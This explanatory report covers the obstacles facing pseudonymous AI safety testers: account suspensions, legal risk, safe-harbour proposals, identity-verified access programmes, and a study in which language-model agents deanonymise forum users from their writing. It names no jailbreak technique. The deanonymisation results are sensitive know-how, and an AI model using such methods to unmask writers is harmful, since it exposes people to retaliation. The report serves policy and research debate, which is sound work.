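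People who try to break a commercial model need an account with the company they are testing, and the company can suspend it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper leaves out the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity.

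In one reported case, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

The rules behind these suspensions are meant to stop misuse. Companies' terms of service forbid users to bypass safeguards, which a safety tester may need to do. Longpre and colleagues thought OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but a researcher planning a project cannot rely on that.

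Testers also face legal risks. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around technical protections on copyrighted works. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. In its terms, Midjourney warned users that if their copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

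In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre said that researchers without connections to the leading companies worried about their chances of working there later. Such fears can change what researchers study and whom they tell about it. Some test text models when image models might reveal a worse problem, and some share a serious flaw only with close contacts. Others choose models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 2, because they can use them without an account that a company could close.

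This evidence comes from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues, who acknowledge that their sample is skewed. It excludes anyone the rules deterred from testing and does not show what proportion of testers lost their accounts.

A pseudonym hides a tester from the public and from future employers, but the company whose model she tests may have her payment card and a record of her queries. If she publishes her exact prompts, staff could search that record and find her account.

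### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed that companies promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the first, a company would not sue a researcher who tested its released models in good faith and followed published rules. It would waive its terms of service for that research and, if someone else sued her, make it known that she had acted in good faith. Under the second, it would try not to suspend her account and would restore it if it was suspended by mistake.

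In return, a researcher would test only the permitted systems and report flaws promptly. She would keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. She would not harm users, and if she came across other people's data, she would stop, report it and delete her copies.

The company could not decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves in their rules for security research, so a researcher could learn only afterwards whether she was protected.

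Because the legal promise depends on what a tester does rather than who she is, it could cover a pseudonymous tester. She would need to give her name only if she had to defend herself in court.

The technical promise is harder to design, because a researcher trying to defeat a safeguard looks much like a criminal trying to do so. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits approve researchers, give them access through the institution's own API keys, and answer for any misuse. This would also suit a pseudonymous researcher, since the university could know her name while the company saw only the university's key. The University of Michigan already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

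An alternative is a transparent appeals process for suspended accounts, ideally with independent reviewers. The company would not have to trust the researcher as much, but she would have no access during the appeal.

Under a safe harbour, a company can promise not to sue researchers, but it cannot protect them from criminal charges. Deliberately making a model produce certain images is illegal in some places, even for research. The promise also doesn't bind third parties, such as the owner of a copyrighted image that a test reproduces.

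### What companies and governments have adopted

Before the proposal was public, OpenAI read a draft and extended its existing safe harbour for security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues found the scope of this promise ambiguous. The word "academic" is a particular problem for a pseudonymous tester, who cannot name her university without making herself easier to identify.

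More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made the case to American policymakers, noting that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also supported a safe harbour, arguing that thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than companies employ or hire to do so, and that these people are more diverse and have fewer commercial ties to developers.

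In October 2024, the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI systems from Section 1201, the rule against circumvention. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, said the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their online platforms rather than from Section 1201. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) stressed that the refusal was not a judgement on the research. Perlmutter's reasoning supports the demand for a technical safe harbour, because a copyright exemption would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

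The US Department of Justice has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). For example, it may not cover a tester who finds that a chatbot encourages self-harm, because that may not be a security flaw.

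HackerOne (2026) published its own framework that January. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research on their own systems, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers against claims by third parties. These promises closely resemble the legal safe harbour that Longpre's team proposed, but they are less clear about suspensions. HackerOne lists Anthropic among its customers, but customers have to adopt the framework separately.

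Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, covers testing information systems solely to find a vulnerability to report. Researchers must notify the company before telling anyone else. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still treated a safe harbour as something companies could promise before any legislation passed. It suggested that they publish explicit permission to test, a channel for reporting many kinds of harm, and a commitment not to retaliate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends considering a safe harbour in agreements with evaluators who work inside companies. This could make them less likely to soften their conclusions for fear of a lawsuit, but it would not help researchers whose identities the company does not know and who therefore have no agreement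 with it.

### Access for people who prove who they are

Companies began to require identification for access while researchers were asking for protection regardless of identity. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced ID-based verification for organisations using its API. An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) noted that the verification checked the organisation rather than each user.

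Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work, checks individuals as well. OpenAI launched it in February 2026 and later added further levels for people willing to authenticate themselves as defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that the programme's model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, refuses fewer security requests than usual. It can also help users look for weaknesses in software without its source code, which is useful both for examining a suspected virus and for finding a way into somebody else's program.

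Individual applicants must pass a government ID check and other identity checks through an outside company, Persona. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also considers signals such as the security of the applicant's device. Since 1 September 2026, members have needed a login credential stored on a physical device, and those without one return to the standard level of access. Organisations applying through OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form are also asked for a professional reason for using the models.

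A pseudonymous researcher might have reported serious flaws for five years without ever misusing one. That record is attached to her pseudonym, but OpenAI's ID check verifies her legal name. She could give OpenAI her documents and keep publishing under the pseudonym without revealing her identity to the public. But if she cited her record to strengthen her application, OpenAI would learn that she was the one who had been criticising it. If she left the record out, she would look like any other applicant, perhaps one without an employer to confirm her professional purpose.

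She might also be refused without learning why. According to a support reply in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the programme allows no retries or appeals, and staff cannot explain or override a result. The safe-harbour proposal, by contrast, includes an appeals process.

The terms for organisations also reverse the legal promise by requiring the customer to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim because someone used the customer's access in breach of the rules. The usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. A university that sponsored unnamed researchers on these terms would take a considerable financial risk.

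OpenAI has good reasons to ask for identification. Whoever buys or steals the password to a respected pseudonymous account also gains its reputation, and a company would have little chance of holding an unknown person responsible for an attack. But pseudonymous testers who refuse to identify themselves can examine only what ordinary customers get, and the model that refuses fewer dangerous requests is open mainly to people the company has approved.

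### Identifying writers from what they write

A researcher can reveal her identity without ever showing identification. Older methods of identifying people needed structured data or many hours of work. In one well-known case, researchers matched supposedly anonymous Netflix film ratings with public IMDb profiles. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify people from ordinary writing.

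They report precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's identifications that are correct. Recall is the share it correctly identified of the people it could have found. A cautious system names few people and is usually right, so it has high precision and low recall.

In the first experiment, an AI agent with web search tried to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. All of them had linked their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers before the agent began. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

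These users had not been trying to hide. A more realistic test used 125 partly redacted interviews, published by Anthropic, in which scientists described how they used AI. The agent investigated the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those identifications correct, though they had to check by hand and could not be certain. Those nine are 27% of the 33 and 7% of the 125.

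The team then built a system that compares large groups of accounts. The table compares its recall at 99% precision with that of a method adapted from the Netflix study.

| Accounts to match | People sought | Accounts searched | Recall, older method | Recall, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A LinkedIn profile and a Hacker News account | 987 | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| One person's posts in different Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
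| One person's Reddit comments before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | Close to 0% | About a third |

The system did worst on the film forums, where it could use only people's opinions of films. Even there, recall at 90% precision rose from 3.1% for people who had mentioned a single film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. A pseudonymous researcher who writes for years on the same subjects resembles the second group.

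How far anyone can trust an identification depends on whether the writer is among the candidates at all. Lermen and colleagues express this as:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of writers who are among the candidates. The system matches a share T of those writers to the right person and a share W to the wrong one. F is the share of writers not among the candidates whom it matches to a candidate.

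Suppose that when a text's writer is among the candidates, a system names the right person 50% of the time and the wrong person 2% of the time. When the writer is not among them, it still names someone 2% of the time. If every writer is among the candidates, 96% of the identifications are correct. If only one writer in 100 is, 20% are correct. An employer that searched its staff for the author of a critical post could easily accuse the wrong person if the author had never worked there.

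A searcher can reduce this danger by acting only on the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues calculated that their system would still have 9% recall at 90% precision if only one writer in 10,000 had a match. This is their least secure result, because that precision requires the system to make false matches for no more than about one in a million of the writers without a true one. The experiment included only 5,000 such writers, too few to measure an error rate that low.

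The experiments have other limits. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try to identify any truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit users. People who link their real profiles are probably easier to find than people who are hiding, and two halves of one account are more alike than a public account and a secret one. Some of the posts may also have been in the models' training data. Removing details thoroughly may still protect writers. In a study by Nyffenegger and colleagues, which the paper cites, even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

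Still, a pseudonymous AI safety researcher is unusually exposed. She may publish papers on the same topics under her own name, and the agent in the interview experiment identified scientists by connecting what they said about their research with public information. Her field is also small, and reducing the pool of Hacker News accounts from 89,000 to 1,000 raised recall at 90% precision from 55% to 68%. If she works for the company she criticises, it can also compare her posts with years of internal messages.

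In these experiments the system relied mostly on facts and interests, so disguising writing style would not have defeated it. Those facts and interests are often what make a researcher's posts worth reading. Some leaks do not depend on what a person writes. Ederer and colleagues, whom the paper also cites, exploited the way an economics forum generated usernames to recover the network addresses behind 66% of its posts.

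### What can vouch for an unnamed source

Readers can judge someone with a track record by how her earlier claims turned out. After Omega's critiques, a funder considering a grant to Apollo Research, then a new organisation, asked the people behind the account for their opinion. The funder did not need their names to decide that their judgement might be worth having.

Anonymous researchers don't need a track record for results that others can reproduce. Suppose an unknown tester claims that a certain prompt defeats a model's safeguards 30% of the time. If someone else tries it 20 times and it never works, the claim is very probably wrong, because a prompt with a true success rate of 30% would fail every time in fewer than one in 1,000 sets of 20 tries. But the company may have changed the model since the original test, so the tester should record the version and date, and ideally have somebody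 repeat the test before she reports the flaw. Claims about events, such as what an executive said in a meeting, can't be checked this way.

When readers cannot check an anonymous source themselves, they need an intermediary who can. A journalist, a university or a panel like the one proposed in *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* could check who the source is, what she stands to gain, and whether her documents look genuine. The intermediary should say which of these it checked, since confirming that someone works at a company does not confirm her story. It also matters who appoints the intermediary. Longpre and colleagues warned that companies might accept only a few partner institutions and exclude the more critical ones.

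The source has to trust the intermediary with her identity, but the intermediary does not have to keep a record of it. She can create a cryptographic key and use it to sign everything she publishes. The intermediary checks her identity once, certifies the key and deletes her name. Readers can then confirm that each new post comes from whoever holds the certified key, even if someone has stolen the password to her account.
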